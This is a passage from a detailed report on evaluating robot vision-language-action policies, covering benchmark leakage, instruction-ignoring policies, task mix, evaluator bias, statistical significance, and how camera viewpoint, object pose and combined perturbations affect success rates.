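The remedy is to keep test conditions out of the training data, which is easier if the evaluator controls both. Ankile and colleagues tested on starting states that no policy had trained from, and on two of their three physical tasks they drew a new set for every round of training. RoboDojo, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, includes 12 simulated tasks with new backgrounds, lighting and target objects, and up to 25 irrelevant objects on the table. Developers also get 100 recordings of simple pick-and-place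 movements in varied scenes, so that their policies don't come to depend on the default wooden table. Those recordings don't come from the test tasks, so they don't reveal the solutions. But training and test images from the same simulator share a visual style. NVIDIA considers this a critical problem, because simulated images don't yet match the quality of real ones.

### Passing for the wrong reason

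An evaluator who rewords an instruction expects a good policy to do the same thing as before. A policy that ignores instructions will also do this, so the evaluator may conclude that it understands language well.

*LIBERO-Plus* contains an example of this. Rewording the instructions did less harm on average than most of the other changes in the suite, and it had particularly little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA. To explain this, the paper considers whether the policy understood the new wording, picked out a few keywords, or largely ignored the instruction. The keyword explanation seemed unlikely because replacing the keywords with common-sense descriptions also made little difference.

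The team then gave the policy a blank instruction. Its success rate on LIBERO-Object hardly changed, presumably because it had learned which object to pick up in each scene. Its performance dropped significantly only on LIBERO-Long. The lack of a significant drop on LIBERO-Goal is surprising, because all ten tasks there share one arrangement of objects and a policy without an instruction should have to guess which task to do.

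In another test, the team kept the scene the same but changed the instruction from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero, and the policy tended to keep going for the original object. Its apparent robustness therefore can't be due to a good understanding of language. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with random letters, the robot still picked up the salad dressing. A later paper, *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, reports that other high-scoring models also don't react to changes in meaning but fail after trivial changes to the scene.

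Training does little to teach a policy to use the instruction if the training scenes already reveal the task. Where the instruction matters more, VLAs do respond to it, as π0 did to different descriptions of the carrot in the toy-kitchen trials by Gao and colleagues.

Evaluators need to test each input with changes that leave the correct action the same, such as rewording the instruction, and with changes that alter it, such as naming a different object in the same scene. A policy that ignores the instruction passes the rewording test but fails when the target changes. In STAR-Gen's terms, rewording is a purely semantic change, while naming a new target is semantic and behavioural. If a suite has only purely semantic changes, evaluators can't tell whether a policy is robust to new wording or ignores the instruction.

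A policy can also pass because the definition of success is too loose. NVIDIA describes a robot that had to put all the plastic bottles in a bin. It put in all the bottles and an orange, and the attempt still counted as a success. RoboLab now logs events such as grasping the wrong object, dropping an object or hitting something with the gripper, so evaluators can notice such cases without watching every video.

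### The mix of tasks

A model's overall score depends on which tasks are in the suite, and its ranking can too. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. It briefly had the highest average score on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, ahead of specialised robot models such as π0.5, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks fall into five categories: generalisation, memory, precision, long tasks and open-ended instructions. Understanding Robots looked at the separate results and found that Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but did poorly on precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models showed the opposite pattern. If the suite had included even a couple more tasks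 of the kind Astra did poorly on, another model might have come first instead. RoboDojo has since split its simulation leaderboard so that systems like Astra no longer compete directly with VLAs.

The mix of tasks in a suite can determine which model scores higher. As an invented example, suppose model A succeeds on 80% of trials in knowledge tasks and 10% in precision tasks, while model B succeeds on 30% and 50%. In a suite of 19 knowledge tasks and 23 precision tasks, A leads by 41.7% to 41.0%. If someone replaces one knowledge task with a precision task, B leads by 41.4% to 40.0%. A buyer who needs tubes put into racks should choose B in both cases, because that is a precision task.

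The disagreement over a ranking like this is about what to measure, so more trials per task would not settle it. Publishing the scores by category lets users apply their own weights. A success rate also leaves out speed unless the evaluator sets a time limit. Understanding Robots reports that Claude Opus 5 put a block in a bowl covered by a piece of paper but took seven minutes, while a specialised model took seven seconds.

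### How evaluators influence the result

The people who run the trials can steer them away from failures without meaning to. Someone who has spent weeks recording demonstrations knows where the robot grasps well, and may put the cup there. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore recommend that the people who record demonstrations don't also evaluate the policy. Their other recommendations include:

- Write down detailed success criteria before the first trial. "The robot poured the ice into the sink" is too vague, because it leaves open whether the cup may fall over afterwards. The person who designed the behaviour should write the criteria and someone else should apply them, which tends to expose gaps.
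- Start all policies from the same conditions, using marks on the table or an image overlay.
- Alternate between the policies in one session, without telling the evaluator which one is running.
- Report the number of trials, the starting conditions and how they relate to the training data, along with a statistical analysis and a description of the failures.

The same success percentages can support very different conclusions depending on the number of trials. One of the pancake policies tested by Kress-Gazit and colleagues succeeded in 15 of 18 trials, and another in 11 of 17. Assuming that every success rate was equally likely before the trials, they calculate an 11% chance that the second policy is better. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, that chance would be almost zero.

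Descriptions of failures can show differences between policies with similar success rates. Of two policies tested on placing an energy bar on a tray, one succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the other in 14. When the first policy failed, it usually hadn't grasped the bar or had dropped it early. The second picked up the bar every time, but sometimes moved away from the tray or put the bar down in the wrong place. A developer would need to fix different problems in each policy.

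Ankile and colleagues followed most of this advice in their trials on physical robots. For each starting state, a card showed the operator where to put the objects, which removed the temptation to choose an easy spot. Every policy then ran from that placement under an anonymous label, and the labels changed from one starting state to the next. The team published videos of all 2,550 trials. These precautions make a comparison fair, but they don't widen the range of conditions tested. If no card places the pen in a difficult position, evaluators won't discover that the position is difficult, even if they are blinded.

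### When a small fixed suite is enough

Many evaluators would reply that they only want to know which of two policies is better, so they don't need to find every failure. For that comparison, they would say, a small fixed suite is repeatable and takes little effort to run.

When both policies run from the same starting conditions, neither can benefit from an easier draw, and the evaluator can focus on the conditions where their results differ. For example, suppose that out of 50 layouts, both policies succeed on 30, both fail on 8, only A succeeds on 10, and only B succeeds on 2. An unpaired comparison of A's 40 successes with B's 32 shows no statistically significant difference at the 5% level ($p \approx 0.07$). A paired test uses only the 12 layouts where the results differ. If the policies were equally good, those 12 would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 2 about 4% of the time, so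 the difference is significant.

Rankings also appear to carry over from one benchmark to another. NVIDIA reports that the order of the policies on RoboLab correlates strongly with their order on RoboArena, which rates policies on physical robots. But even with a fixed set of 120 tasks and well over a thousand trials per policy, RoboLab doesn't reliably separate policies that are close together. Near the bottom of its leaderboard, π0 leads the model below it by 27 successes to 24 in one group of 420 trials, but trails it by 16 to 23 in another group of 840.

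A ranking from a fixed suite is most trustworthy when the gap between the policies' scores is large compared with the uncertainty in them, and when neither policy has trained on the test scenes or both have to the same degree. The policies should also have similar strengths and weaknesses, so that the mix of tasks doesn't decide the order, but this can't be assumed in robotics. Understanding Robots notes that language models' scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together because the major developers all optimise for much the same things, whereas robotics companies often tune a robot for one task. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, one robot beat the human world record for the 100 metres, but robots in that event didn't stop at the end and ran into a barrier.

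A buyer can't tell from a ranking whether the best policy is good enough, since every policy in the comparison may fail in the same corner of the table. A fixed suite is more useful for detecting change, such as the collapse of the shirt-folding policy after the lab reorganisation. An evaluator with 100 trials might use 40 on a fixed set and the other 60 on new configurations, chosen at random or in a deliberate search for failures. If all 60 were random, they would have just over a 95% chance of including at least one configuration from a failure region that covers 5% of the space.

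## How much do object pose and camera viewpoint matter compared with other factors?

In most published comparisons, moving the camera or the object to be picked up hurts a policy's performance more than changing the lighting or the background. Changing the arm's starting pose can matter as much as either. But these rankings depend on how much the evaluator changed each factor and on what the policy had seen in training, so they may not hold for another robot.

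### Changing one factor at a time in simulation

*LIBERO-Plus* tested ten models on the standard LIBERO tasks, then changed one of seven factors at a time. The last column below shows the average drop in success across all ten models.

| Condition | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | Average fall, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 94.2% | 97.1% | none |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% | 62 points |
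| Arm's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60 points |
| Sensor noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 30 points |
| Instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 25 points |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 23 points |

These figures come from the first round of tests. Scores on the finished benchmark, which leaves out many easy variants, differ by a few points. For example, π0 scores 13.8% there with camera changes and 6.0% with a new starting pose.

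The averages don't show how much the models differ. π0's success rate fell most with a new starting pose, but camera changes had the largest effect on UniVLA, another VLA, cutting its success rate from 95.2% to 4.3%. When the camera moved, π0 lost 78 percentage points, while π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs its actions as compressed tokens, lost 19. The ten models also aren't independent, since five are OpenVLA or models derived from it.

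Object layout ranks only fourth, but this understates the importance of object pose because the factor averages the effects of adding irrelevant objects and moving the target. When the team separated the two changes, extra objects lowered success only slightly for five of the models, whereas moving the target lowered it a lot. UniVLA is one of those five, yet it scored 34.3% overall on layout changes, so moved targets must account for most of its loss.

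A policy can make the same movements when a new cup appears at the edge of the table, but it has to reach somewhere else when the target moves. *LIBERO-Plus* interprets the result as a sign that models memorise where the target usually is. This is consistent with tests by Zhou and colleagues, in which robots reached for a bottle that was no longer there.

### What a wrist camera does

OpenVLA-OFT takes images from an external camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. *LIBERO-Plus* also trained a version without the wrist camera, which did almost as well on the original tasks, at 95.3%. When the external camera moved, its success rate fell to 16.8%, compared with 59.7% for the version with both cameras. A third version, with both cameras and joint training on all four LIBERO suites, scored 57.9% under the same change, so differences in the training tasks probably don't explain the gap.

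The likely reason is that the benchmark moves only the external camera, so a policy with a wrist camera keeps one undisturbed view of the gripper and the object. When black frames replaced the external camera's images, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials using the wrist view alone, but they almost never succeeded when both views were black. Those rates are well above π0's 15.8% with a moved camera. An external image from the wrong angle may therefore hurt performance more than no external image, but confirming this would require running both tests on the same policy.

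The wrist camera did not help OpenVLA-OFT when the robot arm started in a new pose. The model scored 37.2% with the camera and 43.7% without it, possibly because changing the arm's joint angles also moves the camera.

### Training on perturbed scenes

Policies can largely overcome camera changes if their training data cover them. *LIBERO-Plus* fine-tuned the jointly trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied scenes. The model's success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its total score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. However, its success rate with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

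This uneven improvement follows from how the team made the data. They replayed the actions recorded in the original demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the runs that succeeded. Replay works when only the camera, lighting or background changes, because the correct motion stays the same. If the target has moved, the old motion ends in the wrong place. The team therefore added extra objects but didn't move the targets, and the data contained no new starting poses.

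The camera result is also less impressive than it looks, because the training views differed from the test views by only 5° around the scene, so the policy had seen something close to every test view. The experiment shows that developers can fix viewpoint failures when they know roughly where the camera will be. Testing whether a policy can cope with a camera in a completely new place would require holding whole regions of viewpoints out of training.

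A weakness in object pose may take more work to fix than an equally large weakness in viewpoint. Simulated demonstrations from new viewpoints take almost no extra work to produce, while demonstrations with moved objects need new motions from a person or a planner.

### Scores in late 2026

Developers of new policies now often report results on *LIBERO-Plus*. They usually train on the original LIBERO demonstrations, then test the policy on all 10,030 variants without further training, as *LeanWAM* (2026) does.

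Several of the newer policies are world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. In *ResWAM*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to predict only the difference between current and future image features, which leaves out the unchanging background. *ΔWAM* (2026) gives extra weight to the parts of the future scene that the robot's actions affect. In *StellaVLA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead gave the policy a demonstration of the same task at test time, with a written description of each step.

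| Policy | Scores from | Camera | Starting pose | Layout | Lighting | Background | Noise | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | *LIBERO-Plus* | 56.4 | 31.9 | 74.2 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 79.5 |
| StellaVLA | Xu and colleagues | 70.5 | 74.8 | 79.3 | 95.7 | 95.2 | 92.8 | 95.3 |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 60.9 | 96.2 | 58.4 | 86.8 | 94.1 | 96.4 | 91.2 |
| ResWAM | Fan and colleagues | 52.3 | 71.0 | 83.2 | 97.7 | 98.3 | 85.6 | 89.9 |
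| π0.5 | *ΔWAM* | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.7 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 89.7 | 85.6 |
| π0.5 | Fan and colleagues | 43.2 | 49.4 | 79.4 | 92.8 | 86.2 | 48.0 | 71.1 |

The three new policies almost always succeed when the background changes, and do nearly as well with changes in lighting, added noise and reworded instructions. Performance has improved most on changes to the arm's starting pose, which was the worst factor for OpenVLA-OFT. ΔWAM now succeeds in 96.2% of those trials. The policies are still weak when the camera viewpoint or object layout changes. ResWAM does no better than OpenVLA-OFT on viewpoint changes, and ΔWAM does worse than OpenVLA-OFT on layout changes.

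The StellaVLA result suggests why layout changes are difficult. Xu and colleagues compared their policy with a control that had the same vision-language model and training data but no demonstration at test time. StellaVLA scored 23.5 points higher than the control under camera changes and 14.7 points higher with a new starting pose, but only 0.1 points higher under layout changes. A demonstration still describes the right steps when the camera has moved, but it describes a path to the wrong place when the objects have moved. The control also lacked StellaVLA's extra training in describing its movements, but that training probably doesn't explain the gains, since the average score was slightly higher without it (86.9% versus 85.1%).

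*Flex-π* (2026) tests a policy that scores about 88.6% overall and can generate actions alone or together with a prediction of the future. Generating the prediction improved performance under changes to the starting pose, layout, instruction and noise, but reduced it under changes to the camera, lighting and background. This may be because the predictions go wrong when the whole picture looks unfamiliar, and then lead the robot to act wrongly.

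These improvements would not show up on the original tasks. *Faster-WAM* (2026) and the older Fast-WAM start from the same pretrained video model and perform comparably on standard LIBERO, but Faster-WAM leads by 26.8 points on *LIBERO-Plus*.

### How far to trust these scores

The two rows for π0.5 show why scores from different papers should be compared with caution. The model name and benchmark are the same in both rows, but the scores differ by 32 points for camera changes and 42 for noise. *Faster-WAM* also lists the higher scores, but it took them from earlier work, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Different fine-tuning settings could explain the gap.

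π0 has the same problem. Alongside the published scores, *ΔWAM* lists a rerun in which π0 succeeded in 61.0% of the camera trials and 40.8% of the starting-pose trials, instead of 13.8% and 6.0%. The most striking numbers in the original study may therefore say more about one fine-tuned copy of π0 than about the model in general. Camera and starting pose were still the two worst factors in the rerun, so the order survives even though the size of the effect doesn't.

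*ΔWAM* reports a total of 87.8%, defined as the success rate over all test variants. However, weighting its seven factor scores by the number of benchmark variants for each factor gives 82.8%. The same calculation gives 85.6% for the higher π0.5 row, close to the reported 85.7%. Unless *ΔWAM* used a different mix of variants, its policy is behind π0.5 overall rather than ahead of it as reported.

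RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, another simulator, applies the same seven kinds of change to two-armed tasks and supports the finding that cameras are still a problem. *ΔWAM* reports scores for six policies on it, and five score lowest under camera changes, between 19.1% and 30.4%. The exception is π0.5, which scores 45.6% under camera changes and 27.6% under changes to the starting pose. Results for layout changes are less consistent between benchmarks. Layout is the ΔWAM policy's worst factor on *LIBERO-Plus*, at 58.4%, but one of its best on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, at 91.3%.

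New lighting and backgrounds still seem to cause problems for policies on physical robots. *ΔWAM* trained policies to move ingredients with a dexterous hand and scored their progress from 0 to 1. The average score for π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.10 with either green light or a new tabletop. The ΔWAM policy's score barely changed on that task, but on whiteboard wiping it fell from 0.80 to 0.33 under green light and to 0.20 with a new background. Each score averages only three trials, so the exact values mean little, but drops this large would be unlikely if the policies handled these changes reliably.

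### Moving both cameras in RoboLab

*LIBERO-Plus* cannot show what happens when the wrist camera moves. In *RoboLab*, NVIDIA's simulated benchmark, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) moved both cameras, though not at the same scale. They tested three policies fine-tuned on DROID, a large public dataset of demonstrations on physical Franka arms. The robot had to put either a banana or both a banana and a cube in a bowl.

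| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects within 10 cm of the usual place | 95% | 55% | 22.5% |
| Objects within 20 cm | 95% | 40% | 20% |
| Objects within 30 cm | 62.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| External camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| Strong shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| New background | 85% | 70% | 25% |

All three policies did worse with a displaced wrist camera than with a displaced external one. Yang and colleagues also used neural posterior estimation to infer how much displacement each policy could tolerate.

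The method turns the usual question around. Instead of asking how likely success is under given conditions, it asks what the conditions were like in the trials that succeeded. Let $\theta = (d_{\text{ext}}, d_{\text{wrist}})$ be the displacements of the two cameras, and let $x$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\theta \mid x = 1) \propto f(\theta)\,p(\theta),$$

where $f(\theta)$ is the success rate at displacement $\theta$ and $p(\theta)$ is the distribution of displacements before anyone looks at the results. If every displacement is equally likely to begin with, the result has the same shape as the success rate itself.

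Yang and colleagues estimate this distribution as follows:

1. They run trials with random displacements and record each pair $(\theta_i, x_i)$.
2. They train a neural network $q_\phi(\theta \mid x)$ to give high probability to the displacements that occurred with each outcome, by minimising $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log q_\phi(\theta_i \mid x_i)$.
3. They set $x = 1$ and draw 5,000 samples of $\theta$ from the network.
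4. They reweight the samples to correct for displacements that came up more often than others in the trials.

All three policies succeeded almost only when the wrist camera was close to its usual place, as shown by a sharp peak near zero in the distribution of its displacement across successes. The distribution was broader for the external camera, so displacing that camera made less difference.

The method is useful when many factors vary at once and some, such as the table's material, are not numerical. But the distribution always adds up to 1, so it doesn't show the overall success rate. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time everywhere and one that succeeds 10% of the time everywhere both produce a flat distribution, so readers also need the success rates themselves.

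One likely reason for the difference between the cameras is that a wrist camera is closer to the object. A sideways shift of 5 centimetres changes the object's direction from the camera by about 9° at a distance of 30 centimetres, but by only about 3° at a metre. Policies also rely on the wrist view for the last few centimetres before a grasp, where small errors matter most. Training data may contribute too, since a wrist camera has the same position on the gripper in every demonstration, while the positions of external cameras can vary.

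### Small samples

Yang and colleagues ran ten trials per task in each camera test. The percentages are consistent with a total of 20 trials per policy for each camera and 40 for each range of object positions. If those totals are right, π0.5 succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with the external camera moved (95% interval 62% to 97%) and 12 of 20 with the wrist camera moved (36% to 81%). If the two cameras mattered equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time.

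The evidence is stronger for the three policies together, with 36 of 60 trials succeeding for the external camera and 19 of 60 for the wrist camera. If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 0.5% of the time. So the direction is probably right for these two tasks, but the detailed curves are much less certain. The 5,000 samples come from a network trained on a few dozen trials, so they add no information beyond those trials. For π0, only 12 of the camera trials succeeded.

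The object shifts show a clearer pattern for one policy. π0.5 succeeded in 95% of trials with objects up to 10 or 20 centimetres from their usual place, then dropped to 62.5% at up to 30 centimetres. That drop is too large to be a likely accident. It also understates the problem, because the 30-centimetre range includes the smaller shifts. If positions were uniform over the area, four-ninths of them would lie within the 20-centimetre range, where the policy succeeds 95% of the time. Its success rate $r$ in the outer part would then satisfy

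$$\tfrac{4}{9}\times 95\% + \tfrac{5}{9}\,r = 62.5\%,$$

which gives $r \approx 37\%$. π0.5 seems to tolerate moderate shifts and then get much worse over a few centimetres.

The other two policies show no clear effect of distance. π0 went from 9 successes in 40 to 8 and then 7, a drop too small to be evidence of an effect. It already fails so often that object shifts can't lower its success rate much further. π0-FAST's larger fall, from 55% to 35%, is not statistically significant either.

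Object position may affect success partly because of the arm's physical limits. In the same analysis, success peaked for objects about half a metre from the robot's base, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the arm's reach. An object's position can therefore make a task difficult even if the object is clearly visible to the policy.

π0's results also reverse the ranking from *LIBERO-Plus*. There, it coped with new lighting (79.6%) and failed when the external camera moved (15.8%). In RoboLab, it succeeded half the time with a moved external camera and never under strong shadows. The simulator, the tasks and the size of the changes all differ, and the samples are small. But the two copies of π0 also had different fine-tuning data, which may matter most.

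### Do varied viewpoints in training explain RoboArena's finding?

Results from physical robots can look far more encouraging. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators at seven universities to compare seven policies trained on DROID. Evaluators chose their own scenes and tasks, often with different camera positions, and ran 4,284 trials in total. Atreya and colleagues describe the policies' ability to work across diverse viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds as a primary strength.

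An obvious explanation is that the policies had seen many external camera positions in training. LIBERO's demonstrations all come from a standard view, so a policy can learn to match each spot in the image to a fixed spot on the table. DROID's demonstrations come from robots in many places, on movable tables with external cameras that can be repositioned, so relying on a fixed match would fail during training.

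Three results fit this explanation. Adding nearby viewpoints to the training data nearly solved the camera problem in *LIBERO-Plus*. In RoboLab, π0.5 trained on DROID still succeeded in 85% of trials after the external camera moved. The policies trained on DROID did worse when the wrist camera moved, and that camera's position relative to the gripper stays the same throughout the dataset.

These results don't isolate the cause, though. The extra training data in *LIBERO-Plus* also varied the lighting, background, noise and instructions. In RoboLab, the wrist and external cameras differ in their distance from the object as well as in their training history. A clean test would be to train three versions of one policy on the same number of demonstrations, recorded from one, five and twenty camera positions respectively, and then test all three from positions not used in any of the training.

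The finding is also weaker than one would expect from the number of trials, because it is a qualitative observation without success rates for different viewpoints. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators' freedom to choose scenes makes it hard to vary the camera angle alone. Their policy rankings don't isolate the effect of viewpoint either, because both policies in a comparison face the same scene. If an awkward camera position hurts both equally, evaluators' preference between them may not change.

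Evaluators probably also pointed the camera at the workspace from roughly where other DROID users would put it. These viewpoints may be new in detail but still resemble the training data. *LIBERO-Plus* moves the camera by as much as 75° around a scene that the policy has only seen from one place. A policy that handles the evaluators' viewpoints could easily fail on those in *LIBERO-Plus*.

The models that Gao and colleagues tested on a physical robot also failed in most trials with new viewpoints, so the difference between simulation and reality doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Varied pre-training doesn't guarantee robustness either. The published version of π0 fine-tuned on LIBERO failed in most trials with a moved camera, despite its long pre-training on robot data. Fine-tuning on data from a single viewpoint may undo some of what a policy learned earlier.

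Varied camera positions therefore plausibly explain much of the difference, but nobody has shown that they do. Either way, an evaluator should compare the intended camera position with those in the fine-tuning data, and test more heavily if the data doesn't cover it.

### Is there a most sensitive factor?

Liao and colleagues also found that, of their three factors, π0 was most sensitive to object position, then camera viewpoint, then table height. This ranking is based on steps of 6 inches for object position, 2.5 feet for the camera and 1 inch for table height.

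To see why the steps matter, let $x_0$ be the usual configuration and let $s_j$ be the size of the change to factor $j$. The fall in performance is

$$\Delta_j(s_j) = f(x_0) - f(x_0 + s_j e_j),$$

where $e_j$ means that only factor $j$ changes. A ranking of these falls is therefore a ranking of particular changes.

All three steps are lengths, so the losses can also be compared per inch, but table height's rank depends on which measure is used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the falls were 60 points for position, 40 for the camera and 20 for height. Per inch, that makes 10 points for position, 1.3 for the camera and 20 for height, so height moves from last place to first. Position stays ahead of the camera on either measure, because a shorter move caused a larger fall.

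An inch isn't a neutral unit, however. One inch is half the range of table heights in that study, but a trivial movement for a camera on a tripod. With angles, lighting or wording, there isn't even a common unit. Yang and colleagues had to deal with this within a single factor, since a camera can both move and turn. They measured displacement as

$$d = \lVert \mathbf{p} - \mathbf{p}_{\text{ref}} \rVert + \beta\,\alpha,$$

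where the first term is the distance in metres from the camera's usual position, $\alpha$ is the rotation in radians and $\beta = 1$. A 10° rotation then counts as much as a 17-centimetre move. That may be reasonable for an external camera, but on a wrist, a 10° tilt could come from a loose screw while a 17-centimetre move would put the camera somewhere else entirely. A different $\beta$ would change the shape of the curves.

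Another weakness of loss per unit is that policies don't get worse at a steady rate. In RoboLab, π0.5 lost nothing when the range of object positions grew from 10 to 20 centimetres, but lost 32.5 points when it grew from 20 to 30. A curve of success against distance would show this, but the five difficulty levels in *LIBERO-Plus* can't be used to plot one because they are based on how many of four models solved each variant, not on how far anything had moved.

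Some comparisons avoid the problem. Two policies can face the same change to the same factor, so it is meaningful to say that one tolerates a 20-centimetre shift better than the other. For comparing different factors, conditions at the robot's intended site can set the size of each change. If $p_j(v)$ is the share of the time that factor $j$ has value $v$ there, the expected loss from that factor alone is

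$$L_j = \sum_v p_j(v)\,\bigl[f(x_0) - f(x_0 \text{ with } x_j = v)\bigr].$$

This is in points of success for every factor, whatever its original unit.

As an example, take π0.5's results in RoboLab and assume a 95% success rate under normal conditions. Suppose that at some site, objects lie in the outer ring, more than 20 centimetres from their usual place, 10% of the time. The external camera is out of place 30% of the time and the wrist camera 5% of the time. The expected drop in success rate is about 6 percentage points for object position, 3 for the external camera and just under 2 for the wrist camera. If the operator adds a tray that keeps the objects within 20 centimetres, the external camera causes the largest expected drop of the three, even though a displaced wrist camera lowers the success rate more each time it happens.

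## When several factors change at once, do their effects add up?

On average, the effects roughly add up, so summing the drops from separate factors gives a usable first guess. For some pairs of factors, though, that guess is wrong by 10 or even 20 percentage points. The better such a rule works, the less an evaluator has to test. With seven factors at five levels each, changing one factor at a time from a base configuration takes 1 + 7 × 4 = 29 configurations. If a simple rule covers the combinations, those 29 are enough to predict all 78,125. If pairs of factors interact unpredictably, the evaluator also needs trials at the 336 configurations with two changes. If triples do too, that adds 2,240 more.

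### Three simple rules

Suppose a policy succeeds from 95 of 100 starting states under normal conditions, from 60 after the camera moves, and from 75 after someone lowers the table. Moving the camera makes the policy fail from 35 more states, and lowering the table makes it fail from 20 more. The combined effect of both changes depends on how many states those two groups share.

- **Additive rule:** the two changes break different states, so 95 − 35 − 20 = 40 remain.
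- **Multiplicative rule:** the two changes act independently. The lower table leaves 75/95 of the working states intact, whether or not the camera has moved, so 60 × 75/95 ≈ 47 remain.
- **Worst-factor rule:** the camera move already breaks every state that the lower table breaks, so 60 remain.

Combined changes can make a policy fail in states where no single change would, but all three rules assume this doesn't happen. For example, if a grasp tolerates an error of 3 centimetres and each of two changes shifts the gripper by 2 centimetres in the same direction, the policy succeeds under either change alone but fails under both. The success rate can then fall below even the additive prediction.

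The additive and multiplicative rules give nearly the same prediction when the drops are small. If two factors each lower a 95% success rate by 5 points, the additive rule predicts 85% when both change, and the multiplicative rule predicts 85.3%. The predictions differ most for factors that cause large drops on their own, as camera viewpoint often does.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

Liao and colleagues report that the effects of several factors add up. In their trials on a physical arm, an unseen camera viewpoint and an unseen table height together lowered the score by roughly the sum of their separate drops. This comparison uses average scores, without a formal test.

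*LIBERO-Plus* reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. The team tested OpenVLA-OFT under six factors, leaving out the instruction because the policy largely ignores it. They applied each factor alone and then all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials per condition. For each pair of factors $i$ and $j$, the paper calculates a "compositionality gap" by pooling the successes from four conditions: no change, only $i$, only $j$, and both. Let $q_{ij}$ be the share of these successes that came with both changes. Let $q_i$ be the share that came with a change to $i$, whether or not $j$ changed too, and define $q_j$ in the same way. The gap is then

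$$\Delta_{ij} = q_{ij} - q_i\,q_j.$$

It is negative if the two changes occur together among the successes less often than they would if they were unrelated.

The gap was negative for every pair. A chi-squared test, which compares the observed success counts with those expected if the two factors acted independently, gave $p < 0.05$ for 12 of the 15 pairs. The three exceptions all involved lighting. The paper concludes that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable".

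### What the gap tests

*LIBERO-Plus* doesn't spell out which rule a gap of zero corresponds to, but it follows from the definition. Write $s_{00}$ for the success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for the rates with one change, $s_{11}$ for the rate with both, and $S$ for the sum of all four. Then

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}}{S} - \frac{(s_{10}+s_{11})(s_{01}+s_{11})}{S^2} = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{S^2}.$$

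This is zero exactly when $s_{11} = s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, which is the multiplicative rule. Now suppose that the drops are perfectly additive, so that $s_{11} = s_{10} + s_{01} - s_{00}$. Substituting this into the numerator gives

$$s_{00}(s_{10}+s_{01}-s_{00}) - s_{10}s_{01} = -(s_{00}-s_{10})(s_{00}-s_{01}).$$

If the drops are additive, the numerator is negative whenever both changes lower the rate. In the example above, with rates of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.75, the additive rule predicts 0.40 and the multiplicative rule predicts 0.47. Additive drops give a numerator of −0.35 × 0.20 = −0.07.

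The two findings can therefore both be true. If OpenVLA-OFT's drops had been perfectly additive for all 15 pairs, every gap would still have been negative. A negative gap is evidence against the multiplicative rule, but it doesn't rule out predicting combinations from single-factor tests.

The studies also measured different things. Liao and colleagues averaged graded scores, while *LIBERO-Plus* counted successes. Effects that add up on one scale may not add up on the other. In the grasping example, the two errors add up exactly, to 4 centimetres, but the success rate stays the same after either change alone and collapses when both occur.

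### Which rule fits the data?

*LIBERO-Plus* reports the success rates needed to compare the rules directly. The predictions below use OpenVLA-OFT's 97.1% success rate on the original tasks as the baseline. This is probably close to the paper's own baseline, because recalculating the chi-squared statistics with it gives nearly the published values.

| Pair of factors | Additive | Multiplicative | Worst factor | Observed |
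|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and arm's starting pose | −0.7% | 23.1% | 39.1% | 19.1% |
| Object layout and starting pose | 13.8% | 28.9% | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Camera and sensor noise | 31.7% | 42.2% | 57.3% | 36.7% |
| Object layout and lighting | 56.8% | 60.7% | 71.8% | 57.2% |
| Camera and background | 46.0% | 50.6% | 57.3% | 37.7% |
| Background and sensor noise | 60.2% | 63.1% | 71.5% | 51.1% |

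The multiplicative rule overestimates performance for all 15 pairs, by 3 to 13 points. The additive rule underestimates it for eight pairs and overestimates it for seven. Its errors nearly cancel on average, but its typical error is about 6 points, not much better than the multiplicative rule's 7.

The additive rule is least accurate when each change causes a large drop on its own. For a moved camera and a new starting pose, it predicts a success rate below zero, but the policy still succeeded in 19% of trials. When a new background is combined with a moved camera or a noisy image, the rule instead overestimates success by 8 or 9 percentage points. Adding up the separate failures can't explain this gap, so the policy must have failed under the combination in some scenes that it could handle under either change alone. Perhaps it uses familiar parts of the background to compensate for an odd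 viewpoint or a blurred image, though we can't confirm this from success rates.

The data from Liao and colleagues also contain a large exception. Before collecting extra demonstrations for the pot task, they measured average scores at two table heights and with two camera positions, all of which the original demonstrations covered:

| Average score out of 6 | Camera at the back | Camera on the right |
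|---|---|---|
| Table at 3 inches | 4.06 | 3.83 |
| Table at 1 inch | 3.43 | 1.00 |

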